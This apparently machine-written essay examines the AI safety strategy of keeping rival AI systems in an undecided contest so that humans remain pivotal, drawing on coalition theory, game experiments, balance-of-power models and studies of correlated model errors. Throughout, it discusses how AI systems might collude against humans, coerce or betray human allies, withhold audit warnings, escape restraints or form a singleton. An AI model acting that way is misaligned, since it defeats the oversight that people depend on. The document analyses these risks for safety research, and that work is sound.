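# Keeping contests among AI systems undecided so that humans keep the deciding weight

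## The strategy and the question of whether it can last

Keeping contests among AI systems undecided is an AI safety strategy for a world where some AI systems are stronger than the people who built them. Developers cannot yet verify that a very capable system is free of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what humans want, because a system that conceals such goals well may behave the same under test as one that lacks them. Most work on this problem tries to make each system trustworthy by itself, whereas this strategy relies on the relations among systems. If several systems pursue incompatible goals and none can overcome the rest, each may depend enough on human help, or on avoiding human opposition, that humans keep a say in what happens.

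In politics, a small party that sits between two large ones can decide who governs, although it could never govern alone. The German sociologist Georg Simmel called someone who profits from a conflict between two others the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the rejoicing third". The hope is that humanity could take this position among AI systems, though it is much less clear whether humanity could keep it.

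### Five claims and what each depends on

As an argument, the strategy runs through five claims.

1. Several AI systems have goals that conflict. This fails if the rivals settle with each other at human expense. Cooperation between rival AI systems against the interests of the humans who rely on their rivalry is collusion.
2. None of the systems can beat all the others. Their conflict is then an undecided contest, in which no party can yet defeat or permanently dominate the rest. The opposite is a decisive win, a lead large enough for one party to disable or control everyone else. Growth largely settles which of these comes about, since a small lead may shrink over time or may feed on itself.
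3. Human support can tip the contest. A party is pivotal if it can change who prevails by choosing which side to support. That is a matter of coalition arithmetic, and weak parties sometimes pass the test.
4. Each system therefore has a reason to treat humans well. How good a reason depends on leverage, meaning what humans can withhold from an AI system or inflict on it if bargaining fails.
5. Humans can keep it that way. To do so they would have to act as a balancer, a party that supports whichever side is weaker so that neither side wins. A balancer needs a reliable measure of the rivals' strength and something of value to move from one side to the other.

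Being able to tip the contest does not guarantee that humans will be treated well. An AI system that needs human factories to beat its rival could pay for them, but it could also seize them or threaten the people who run them. Paying is the better choice for the AI only if humans can punish coercion heavily enough to deter it, or if a rival would offer them better terms. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) removes these two protections one at a time. It begins with humans who can credibly punish a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. It then considers a superintelligence that is too strong to punish but must still compete with rivals for what humans produce. Next it removes the rivals, and in the bleakest case the superintelligence also has no long-term stake in humanity. The strategy matters most in the second case, where humans can no longer punish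 the superintelligence but it still has rivals.

### Two rivals and a weaker third

Suppose two rival AI systems, A and B, have strengths of 5 and 4, and humans, H, have a strength of 2. Strength includes everything that helps a side win, such as computing power, money, weapons, labour and control of power stations. The side with the larger total strength wins.

If H stays out, A beats B by 5 to 4. If H joins B, they beat A by 6 to 5, and if H joins A, they beat B by 7 to 4. H is the weakest of the three but decides who wins. Staying neutral would be a mistake, because A would defeat B and then face H alone. An outright win for B would be no better for H, because B would then outweigh H by 4 to 2. H wants A to hold back because H might join B, and B to hold back because H might leave.

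Now raise A to 7 and leave the others where they are. B and H together have 6, A can beat both at once, and nothing H does affects the result. In general H is pivotal while the gap between the two AI systems is smaller than H's own strength:

A − B < H

When A is the stronger AI system, this is equivalent to A being unable to beat B and H combined. So in this example the contest is undecided exactly when H is pivotal, provided that A and B remain opponents. If they join forces, they have 9 against H's 2, and H has no sides to choose between.

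Growth in the AI systems weakens the humans' position even when neither system gains on the other in relative terms. Suppose A and B both double, to 10 and 8, while H stays at 2. The gap between them also doubles and now equals H's full strength, so the best H can do for B is a tie. After another doubling, to 20 and 16, the gap is 4 and H can no longer affect the outcome. To remain pivotal, humans would need the gap to stay small in absolute terms, or their own strength to grow along with it.

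Real strength can't be reduced to a single number, because computing power and public trust have no common scale. The example still helps show which claim an objection is against.

### Many systems are not yet a contest

A company can run a million copies of one AI model, all with the same owner and the same goals. This is plurality, but it gives an outsider no rivals to play off against each other.

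The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton, from *What is a Singleton?* (2005), marks the difference. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could challenge would all qualify. Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. It could also form without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced agents came to accept the same values, or if a single moral code spread because those who followed it favoured one another.

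The rivalry between A and B could therefore end with A winning, but the two might also merge, reach a binding agreement or drift towards the same goals, and counting the systems would not reveal these last three outcomes. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that contrasts one dominant AI with many, describes the outcome with many AIs as a fairly stable equilibrium in which they partly compete and partly cooperate. The balance between the two matters a great deal for humans, because the AIs may cooperate in ways that leave humans out.

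Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His evidence was mainly the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies, which is only suggestive. He added that a singleton might be stable for ever if surveillance and other security technology let it stop internal challenges. An undecided contest has to survive year after year, because a singleton of that kind would only have to arise once to end it permanently.

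How much this counts against the strategy depends on how long humans mean to rely on it. A permanent strategy needs all five claims to hold indefinitely, however capable AI systems become, while a temporary one needs them to hold only until something better is ready, such as a reliable method of checking an AI system's goals. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, accepts leverage only as a temporary measure. A temporary strategy also requires somebody to use the time it provides and to know roughly how much of it is left.

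### Three ways to produce a standoff

One method is to have many rivals. If C, D and E also compete with A and B, a leader has more opponents to overcome, and a deal among all of them may be harder to arrange.

Another is to make humans the third party who gains. Here the number of AI systems matters less than humans' share of total strength and their freedom to shift it. In the example, this means protecting H's strength of 2 and keeping it uncommitted.

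Staggered capability means deliberately making the rival AI systems unequal in strength. A developer might build systems at capability levels 5, 4 and 3 instead of three systems at level 5. Humans understand weaker systems better and can trust them further, so the strongest system has to get past a series of AI watchers as well as people. The drawback is that one system is always stronger than the others.

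These methods can work together, but they conflict in some ways. Equal rivals keep the gap between A and B small, which helps humans who want to be pivotal, while a ladder is designed to create gaps.

### Brin's proposal

The science fiction writer and futurist David Brin has argued for years for rivalry among AIs, though he was not the first to do so. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies, published an early passage of his in which humans look up at "a great diversity of mega minds" that contend under civil rules and hold one another to account. The post, *Mind Children*, credits the same way of thinking to an earlier book of that title by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested in 1988 that "AI systems can control AI systems", a line quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*. That chapter takes the United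 States Constitution as its model because the framers set institutions with limited powers against each other instead of counting on virtuous rulers. It argues that an agent has an interest in upholding the common framework as long as it is a small player among many, which is a demanding condition because it requires the contest to be still undecided.

Brin starts by complaining about how experts picture AI. They imagine it as the obedient property of a corporation or government, as something that copies itself into every crevice, or as one all-powerful machine. *Contemplating life* (2024) uses the example of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had forecast that millions of AI agents would start to work together on problems. Brin feared that such proliferating systems would either choke the internet or fuse into a single power. He also doubted that ethical rules built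 into an AI would hold, because very intelligent beings under a legal code become lawyers and find the gaps, and only equally skilled lawyers can keep up with them.

Brin's alternative is a population of distinct AI individuals, each answerable for what it does. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) sets three conditions. The most powerful AIs must have incentives to become separate individuals, because he thinks real rivalry is impossible among systems that one company or politburo controls. They must earn rewards for exposing each other's faults, and he suggests memory, processor space or access to real-world resources. And an AI that grows larger while behaving well should be able to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, of a size that keeps the competition fair. Brin calls this last condition tricky, but it is the one that keeps the AIs in balance, since without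 it the most successful informer would accumulate hardware until it had no rivals left.

As evidence, he cites the history of markets, democracy, science, courts and sport, which all use rule-bound competition to catch errors and restrain the powerful. The record is impressive, but the competitors were humans of broadly similar ability who depended on the public that judged them. Neither condition is certain to hold in contests among AI systems.

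Another difficulty is that someone has to own the memory and processors used to reward informers. In his notes to *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), Brin wants AIs to go on holding each other accountable after corporations and governments have lost control, but by then humans may have no rewards left to offer. He answers in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that intelligent AIs will see how much more creative open societies have been than hierarchies, and might then find the courage to adopt the same methods. He allows that they might instead shrink back and persuade themselves that dominance is for the best. The proposal then depends on a hope about what AIs will value, which the strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

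In the same post, Brin concedes that AIs could easily divide into separate units but might find it much harder to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. He also accepts that competition soon collapses unless some entity makes the rules, and he imagines a very light-handed "overmind" that would make them. Bostrom had already described almost the same thing, a barely detectable enforcer of background conditions, as one possible singleton. A version of Brin's world that lasted might therefore be a contest inside a singleton, and human safety would then depend on the overmind's character.

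Brin (2026), in the post *AIlien Minds*, an update to his book of that name, adds that leashes and isolated servers give AIs an incentive to escape, and that individuality needs positive rewards. A reader, Duncan Cairncross, replied that each human runs on their own hardware, and wondered whether an AI without its own hardware can count as an individual. This affects the arithmetic, because if A can run on B's machines or copy itself onto them, 5 and 4 are not stable quantities.

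### Karnofsky's checks and balances

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a more modest arrangement in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, although some applicants are manipulative. The child cannot judge them directly, but might be able to have them criticise each other and then check only simple factual claims.

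For AI this means training some systems to criticise the plans of others, audit their behaviour at random and look inside them for signs of unintended aims. The auditors would earn reward for different things than the systems they audit. Karnofsky gives the example of security flaws in software. A misaligned AI that finds a flaw might keep quiet and save it for later. But suppose several AIs earn reward only by reporting flaws, each must find some that the others missed, and none can predict the others well. An AI that stays silent then forgoes its reward and gains little, because another system may soon report the same flaw.

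In this case humans are judges rather than the fighting force they are in the example, and their weight comes from control over training. Brin would presumably object that systems under one developer are not true rivals. That may not matter for catching deception, as long as the systems' rewards actually conflict. It matters more for the larger question, because a developer who can retrain or switch off every competitor already controls the contest, and everyone else has to trust that developer.

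Karnofsky names two ways the scheme could fail. The first is that the AIs might coordinate against humans, with auditors holding back their most important warnings. He suggests hindering this by making the systems different enough, and some could be deliberately limited, which amounts to staggered capability. The second is that an argument between two AIs might become too hard for a human to judge, much as an eight-year-old may have no way to tell who is right when one adult accuses another of lying. He also thinks methods that work at first could break down as developers build more capable systems. He doesn't estimate the chance of success, and says he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90.

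### What the critics deny

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that very capable AIs would not stay rivals where humans are concerned, since they could strike a bargain that leaves humans out. Drexler has replied that developers can make such collusion hard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that negotiation does not protect a party once the other side can destroy it with high certainty. Bostrom doubts that a world of independent powers will last. In a reply to Brin quoted in the Foresight post on Moravec's book, the writer Michael Anissimov argued that AIs would not care about an invitation to join human society, because the motives that make people respond to one evolved over millions of years of group life.

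The post answered Anissimov that gratitude does not matter, because the advantages of belonging to civilisation are so great that belonging to it will be AIs' only rational choice. This argument holds for as long as civilisation supplies something AIs cannot provide for themselves. Mohseni denies that it will continue to do so, and argues that competition among AIs improves humans' position only while the AIs still depend on humans.

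## How the weakest of three parties can decide the outcome

### Simmel's three kinds of third party

A third party can settle a conflict between two others, profit from it or start it. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (published in English in 1902), Simmel worked out what each of these requires. He held that adding a third party changes a relationship far more than adding a fourth.

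A mediator tries to end the conflict by carrying each side's claims to the other without the anger, but succeeds only if peace already suits both. An arbitrator also decides who is right, and both sides have to trust that judgement beforehand. Simmel thought impartiality was easier for someone with no stake in a dispute than for someone equally close to both sides, which is why medieval Italian cities often brought in judges from elsewhere. Humans who rely on rivalry among AI systems are badly placed to mediate, because they want the rivalry to continue.

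The *tertius gaudens* is a third party that gains for itself from a conflict between two others, sometimes without doing anything. The two rivals may be so occupied with each other that the third party can take something one of them would otherwise have contested. Or one rival may do the third party a favour to annoy the other. Simmel traced the early English laws protecting workers partly to the Tories' spite against Liberal manufacturers.

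More often, the third party gains because both rivals want its support. The rivals may already be enemies, like two hostile states seeking an ally, and then the third party's choice begins the serious fighting. Or they may be enemies only because both want its favour, like two sellers competing for the same customer, and then the choice ends the quarrel. Humans decide the outcome in both cases, but they would be much safer as the customers of competing AI systems than as the arms suppliers in a war between them. Simmel's fullest example is customers in a free market, whose wishes sellers try to guess before the customers express them. Yet customers depend on the sellers as a group, so "a coalition among them would at once reverse the relationship".

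Another of Simmel's essays, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, adds that a subordinate needs some power, and some freedom in using it, to profit from a quarrel between two superiors. The quarrel will often crush a subordinate who depends on them entirely.

Someone who divides in order to rule stirs up conflict on purpose. According to Simmel, the Incas split each people they conquered into two roughly equal halves and gave the two chiefs slightly different ranks. Chiefs of equal rank might have led a revolt together, and a chief of much lower rank might have accepted second place. The slight difference made one chief insist on leading and the other refuse to follow. The method requires rivals with something to be jealous about, and it works best where they are already hostile. Conquerors also back the stronger of two victims until the weaker is gone, then attack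 their isolated ally. A balancer supports the weaker side instead, but an AI system could use the conqueror's method on humans by accepting their help against its rival and then attacking them.

The third party can lose its advantage even if the rivals never unite. Simmel gives the example of English trades that fought over which had the right to do a given job. Employers could push down each trade's wages by threatening to hire the other. The proposed remedy was a standard wage for each kind of work, whichever trade did it. The trades would still compete for the job, but employers could no longer use the rivalry to cut pay. Two AI systems could similarly agree on a rule for dividing computing power, even if their goals still conflicted.

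### How little strength is enough

Simmel had already noticed that H's power to decide the outcome depends on the gap A − B, not on the size of the rivals, so H can be pivotal whether A is 5 or 5,000.

Power indices measure a party's ability to decide the outcome. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, counts the winning coalitions that would be too weak to win if the party left. The party's index is its count divided by the sum of all parties' counts.

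Suppose that A and B each have a strength of 45, H has 10, and a coalition needs more than half the total of 100 to win. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with H, B with H, and all three together. Each pair fails if either member leaves, so the three pairs give six marks. The coalition of all three gives none, because any two would still win without the third. Each party therefore has two of the six marks and an index of one third, although H is less than a quarter as strong as A or B.

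Now let A have 52, B 38 and H 10. The winning coalitions are A alone, A with B, A with H, and all three. A gets all four marks, and B and H get none. Game theorists call a player in H's position a dummy, which *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) defines as a player who belongs to no minimal winning coalition, meaning a winning coalition that would lose if any member left.

H's index falls all at once. If the total stays at 100 and H stays at 10, H's index stays at one third as A rises from 45 to 49, but is zero once A reaches 51. Anyone watching only the index would see no decline until H had already lost its influence.

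The index does not reflect growth either. If A and B grow to 900 each while H stays at 10, the total is 1,810, any pair still has more than half of it, and H's index is still one third. But H can now offset a gap of only about 1 per cent of a rival's strength, down from about 22 per cent.

These calculations assume that the stronger side always wins. Real contests involve luck, which makes a small ally much less valuable. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. With strengths of 45, 45 and 10, A has a 55 per cent chance if H joins it and a 45 per cent chance if H joins B, so H's choice moves the odds by 10 percentage points. With 900, 900 and 10, it moves them by about half a percentage point. A rival might offer H something for that, but probably not much.

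### When the bystander wins

Fighting uses up strength, so a bystander can also profit without joining anyone. Imagine three gladiators with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Whoever has the turn must attack one of the others. The weaker of the two dies, and the survivor loses as much strength as the dead man had. The last gladiator alive wins. There are three possible first fights:

- 5 fights 4, survives with 1, and then loses to 3.
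- 5 fights 3, survives with 2, and then loses to 4.
- 4 fights 3, survives with 1, and then loses to 5.

Of the three gladiators, the one who stays out of the first fight always wins. The gladiator who has to move first therefore cannot win, but he decides which of the other two does by choosing whom to fight. If the rules allowed waiting, all three would wait.

This changes the advice for H in the earlier example, where A, B and H had strengths of 5, 4 and 2. Staying neutral was a mistake there because A lost no strength by beating B. Under the gladiators' rule, A would survive with a strength of 1 and H could beat it. In general, A survives with a strength of A − B, so H beats the survivor if A − B < H. This is also the condition for H to be pivotal, so whenever H could decide the contest by joining a side, it could instead stay neutral and beat the survivor.

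The peace breaks down if the winner of a fight loses only a small enough fraction *c* of the loser's strength. After beating 4, the strongest gladiator has 5 − 4*c* left, which is more than 3 whenever *c* is below one half. If *c* is a quarter, he has 4 left and goes on to beat 3, so he now has good reason to start a fight.

If the winner captures some of the loser's strength, even the middle gladiator may want to start. Suppose he beats 3 and takes over half of that strength. He then has 5.5 and can beat 5. Wars between armies usually cost the winner a good deal, but an AI system that seized its rival's data centres intact might end the fight stronger than it began. Humans would then gain nothing by standing aside. (Three-way duels between shooters who sometimes miss can also favour the weakest, for a different reason: the two better shots aim at each other.)

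### Whom people choose as allies

This arithmetic doesn't show that anyone will pick the weak party as a partner. In 1956, the American sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of who would join whom. He assumed that stronger people can control weaker ones and try to, that everyone prefers controlling two others to controlling one, and controlling one to controlling none, and that allies add their strengths together. He also assumed that a strong member who tries to force a weaker one into a bad alliance will provoke an alliance against the attempt.

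If three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two can beat the third. The middle player would control only the weakest by joining the strongest, but would control both of the others by joining the weakest. The middle player therefore prefers the weakest as a partner, while the strongest would accept either. Caplow predicted that the weakest player would be in whichever pair formed. That player would be the junior partner, and in Shenoy's mathematical restatement of the theory the junior partner gets one third of the control, the senior partner two thirds and the outsider none.

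The psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 on thirty groups of three men, who played a simple board game for 100 points a round. The players drew weights, and on each roll of a die every player moved forward by the number rolled times his weight. They all started from the same square, so the player with the highest weight would win if nobody formed an alliance. Any two players could form one by agreeing how to split the prize. They then merged their counters and added their weights, and they could not break the agreement.

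Each group played three rounds with each of six sets of weights, making 90 rounds per set across all groups. Shelly's 1968 thesis, *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions*, gives the counts, although those for weights of 3, 1 and 1 add up to only 87.

| Weights of A, B and C | A with B | A with C | B with C | No pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33 | 17 | 30 | 10 |
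| 3, 2, 2 | 13 | 12 | 64 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 24 | 40 | 15 | 11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 20 | 59 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 62 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 60 |

When the players had weights of 4, 3 and 2, the weakest was in the winning pair in 79 of the 90 rounds, the middle player in 68 and the strongest in only 29. In 41 of the 88 pairs that formed, the weaker partner got an equal share of the prize. When one player outweighed the other two combined, most rounds ended without a pair. A few players formed alliances even then, including some alliances that could not win, which suggests that not everyone understood the game.

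Players do not seem to have avoided the strongest mainly because a weaker partner would accept a smaller share of the prize. The sociologist William Gamson proposed that explanation. He argued that people expect a share in proportion to their strength, so players look for the weakest partner who is still strong enough to help them win. Shelly's own experiment allows a check on this. He had forty groups play at separate panels, where they chose partners with switches and could not talk. In half the groups, every pair had to split the prize equally, so a weak partner got as large a share as a strong one. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players still paired up in 11 of those 20 groups, compared with 14 of the 20 where the split followed the weights, although these numbers are small.

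Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood suggested in 1960 that the players were confused. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any two players can win together, so all three have the same real power, and a player who shuns the 4 is reacting to a weight that gives its holder no advantage. When Kelley and Arrowood had groups play these weights repeatedly, the three possible pairs formed at more equal rates. Vinacke and three colleagues replied in 1966 with an experiment in which they explained the real distribution of power to some players. Shelly reports that this produced no general shift, although the players who understood the explanation best did form the three pairs more evenly.

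If Kelley and Arrowood are right, very capable AI systems would not make the same mistake, and humans should not expect to be on the winning side nearly nine times in ten. If each pair formed equally often, the weakest player would still be in two out of three pairs.

Later experiments show how much the result depends on the rules. Jerome Chertkoff used a game modelled on a political convention, where a candidate needs a partner's votes to win. In the version closest to Vinacke and Arkoff's, the pair included the weakest player in 23 of 24 groups. When Chertkoff made a pair's later success uncertain and gave the strongest player better prospects, that player became the most popular partner. De Young similarly found that players chose weaker partners more often when any pair was certain to win, but sought the strongest possible pair when winning was a matter of probability. This counts against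 the strategy, since a contest between AI systems would surely involve a lot of chance.

In Preston's study, forty groups played thirty games each, and players could break their alliances. Players who allied with the weaker of their two opponents scored higher, but players mostly chose the stronger one at first. Competitive players kept doing so, while cooperative players gradually moved towards weaker partners.

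Some groups avoided the contest by agreeing to a three-way tie, in which no player is pivotal and none loses. Vinacke and Gullickson (1963), in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*, repeated the board game with children and adolescents. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, six of the ten groups of boys aged seven and eight agreed to such a tie at least once, but none of the ten groups of boys aged 14 to 16 did. Among college students playing with equal weights, half the groups of women agreed to one at least once, compared with 7 per cent of the groups of men.

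The largest difference between these games and the strategy for AI is that the experimenters protected the weak player. In Vinacke and Arkoff's game, a player with a weight of 4 could not threaten the player with a weight of 2 into an alliance, or win with that player's help and then keep all 100 points. Humans allied with a stronger AI system would have no experimenter to enforce the agreement.

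### What H must be able to do

To use its position, H has to know which rival needs help. Suppose H's estimate of A's strength is off by 5 per cent. If A has 45 units, the error is about 2, which is small compared with H's 10. If A has 900, the error is 45, and H could easily strengthen the side that was already ahead.

H also has to be able to join either side, and both rivals have to believe that it might. If every human factory ran on A's software, A would know that H could not join B, and would only have to offer H a slightly better outcome than H would get if B won. Simmel describes how England influenced France and Spain in the sixteenth century simply because it could join either one. He adds that only a considerable power can do this, because strength held in reserve loses much of its effect. But the easier it is for H to change sides, the less an ally can rely on H's promises and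 the less it will offer in return for them, a drawback that the board game did not show.

Finally, H has to act while B can still fight. Suppose A and B start equal, and A grows by 2 per cent a year while B does not grow. If each starts at 45 and H has 10, A needs about ten years to outgrow B and H combined. If each starts at 900 and H still has 10, A needs less than seven months. In that time, humans would have to notice A's lead, agree that it mattered and move their support to B, assuming they still had something B needed.

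## Whether more rivals make a standoff safer

Adding a rival makes an outright win harder. In the example with strengths of 5, 4 and 2, A needs a strength of just over 6 to beat everyone at once. Adding a third AI system, C, with a strength of 5 raises that to just over 11.

C's arrival also makes H irrelevant. However the three AI systems split into two camps, the weaker camp is at least 4 behind, and H can add only 2. If a fourth system, D, then joins with a strength of 4, A and B can face C and D at 9 each, and H decides the outcome again. Suppose the AI systems are equally strong, each is stronger than humans, and all of them take sides. Humans can then decide the outcome only if the number of systems is even and they split equally. Real strengths would differ, and a large number of unequal rivals can split in so many ways that some of the splits will be close, but humans would still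 have to hope that the rivals lined up in one of those.

A contest can therefore become harder for any one system to win while humans lose their say in it.

### How three rivals can keep each other alive

Political scientists have asked the same question about states. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modeled states that can attack each other and absorb each other's resources, with nobody to enforce their agreements. A system is stable if every state survives. Wagner found that when one state's gain is always a loss for others, systems of two, three, four or five states can be stable, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number.

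The arithmetic partly explains why. Two states are safe from each other only if they are exactly equal. Among three, the other two can stop any state that has no more than half of the total, so even a quite weak state can be worth saving. With four, a state may be too weak to be useful as an ally, as happened to H when C arrived.

Suppose A and B, with 5 and 4 units of resources, attack H, which has 2. H can't hold off both, so it turns all its strength on B, and A takes H's resources unopposed. Once A holds more than 5.5 of the 11 units, it can beat B and H combined, so B has to break off its attack and join H before then. H survives with fewer resources because B could not trust A to stop. How much H keeps depends on how fast A absorbs resources compared with how fast B and H can redirect theirs. If an AI system could take over a data centre in minutes and its opponents needed a week to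 agree on a response, H would lose this protection.

H might do better by giving A 0.5 at the start, an idea that Wagner credits to Robert Powell and Emerson Niou. A would then have 5.5, exactly half of the total, against 4 for B and 1.5 for H. A party with exactly half is safe because the others combined can only match it. A can't beat B and H either while they stay united, and they have a strong reason to, since A could use any fight between them to pass 5.5. H gives up a quarter of its strength for a peace in which no party can gain by attacking. This works only if H completes the transfer before B responds. If B has time for a counter-offer, B and H will prefer to join forces against A.

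Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) call this frozen peace resource stability and distinguish it from system stability. Under system stability, no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resource stability also requires that shares of wealth and power change only when some economies grow faster than others. System stability would protect humans poorly, because their share could still shrink from 2 to 0.1. Resource stability would protect their share from seizure, but not from uneven growth. If A holds exactly half and then grows 1 per cent while the others stand still, it can beat all of them combined.

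In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) are cautious about what such models prove. They assume a single resource that states can divide as finely as they like and that also measures their ability to win. Their main conclusion is that a balance of power keeps every state sovereign in at least one abstract world, comparable to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

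Wagner also found that states may be less secure if they can make binding agreements. A and B could agree to divide H, with 0.5 going to A and 1.5 to B. Each would end with 5.5, so neither could beat the other, and H would be gone. H survives in the model because B cannot stop A from taking more than 0.5. AI systems might be better than states at binding themselves, for example by letting each other inspect their code.

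These models assume players who calculate perfectly. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) instead studied people, who played a simulation of international politics over the internet in groups of seven. Van Belle compared the distribution of power with the number of players left at the end, and used the data to test five hypotheses. Analyzing each factor separately gave clear statistical results, but combining them produced what he calls "a modest surprise". The two influences are hard to separate in any test of this kind, because a player who drops out changes both the number of rivals and the distribution of power.

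Rivals can also survive without being at peace. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three periods of ancient and medieval history and concludes that systems with three great powers are more warlike than systems with two or many. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, much as the strategy for AI requires. But when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what it has. Two of the cases are Chinese, the Three Kingdoms and the late Northern and Southern Dynasties, and both ended with a single state ruling the country.

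### What firms do as their number grows

More rivals might also make collusion harder. Economists have tested this by having volunteers act as competing firms. In one common design, known as Cournot competition, each firm repeatedly chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms collude by holding back output to keep the price high.

Each firm is then tempted to cheat by producing more while the others hold back. The temptation grows with the number of firms, because a member of a large cartel gets only a small share of the joint profit. In the simplest case, with a straight-line demand curve and no costs, a firm that cheats on an equal cartel of *n* firms multiplies its profit for that round by

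(n + 1)² / 4n

This is a gain of 12.5 per cent with two firms, 56 per cent with four and about 200 per cent with ten.

In most of the experiments, firms colluded less when they had more rivals. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found in 2004 that markets with two firms were more collusive than markets with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* also describes work by Fonseca and colleagues, in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and then to two. The difference between two firms and three seems smaller, and in one experiment it was not statistically significant among participants who were managers. Firms that compete by setting prices behave similarly. In *24*, an experiment with markets of two, three and four firms, collusion and prices were lower when there were more firms.

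Short experiments could miss collusion that takes time to develop. An earlier study found that markets that looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two firms, but with four firms, no market became permanently collusive in 1,200 rounds, and average output stayed above the level at which no firm could gain by changing only its own output.

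The incentive to cheat should carry over to AI systems, but only if humans can still reward the system that cheats, as customers reward a firm by buying its extra output. Fonseca and colleagues found their effect among firms that could not communicate, whereas AI systems could probably exchange messages faster than humans could read them. The volunteers who played the firms also decided separately, which ten copies of the same model might not do. Experiments that put AI systems in the place of the firms test more directly whether the effect carries over.

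### Ten rivals that count as two

Suppose A has nine rivals and a one in two chance of disabling any one of them. If their defences have nothing in common, A's chance of disabling all nine is 1 in 512. But if all nine run the same vulnerable software, an attack that works on one works on the rest, and A's chance is one in two again. Rivals could also share a weakness because they depend on the same supplier of chips or electricity, or learned the same mistakes from the same training data.

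Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Someone who averages several estimates gains less from each new one if the estimates tend to be wrong together. If *r* is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *n* estimates are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8. A hundred would count as 1.98, and no number would be enough to reach 2, because the limit is 1/*r*.

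The formula is only an illustration when applied to rival AI systems. It measures how much information a set of estimates contains, but two AI systems with the same blind spots may still be enemies with incompatible goals. The formula comes closest to fitting proposals like Karnofsky's, where AI systems check each other's work.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Some safety systems run several programs written by different people for the same task, in the hope that the programs will not fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope and found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

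### How alike the leading models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine leading models from seven model families. The models judged how one sentence related to another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

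Humans who cannot check the answers themselves would find it hard to pick out the right one, even when one of the systems gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best model achieved alone. Someone relying on the vote would have missed an available right answer on about 14 per cent of the questions.

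Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, also found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

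If more capable models continue to make more similar mistakes, rivals will become less independent as they become more powerful, which is when the strategy most depends on their differences. The tests may partly explain this pattern, though. An accurate model's few remaining mistakes tend to be on questions with a tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key, and other accurate models will make the same mistakes.

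*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. By the formula, the three would count as about 1.2 forecasters. But an unexpected event surprises everyone, so even forecasters with nothing in common would show some correlation on this measure.

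Averages over pairs can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose each of three systems fails against half of all attacks, and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. All three might fail together against a quarter of attacks or against none, and the pairwise figures would be the same. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, whereas a statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. The difference rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that some weaknesses are common to the whole market.

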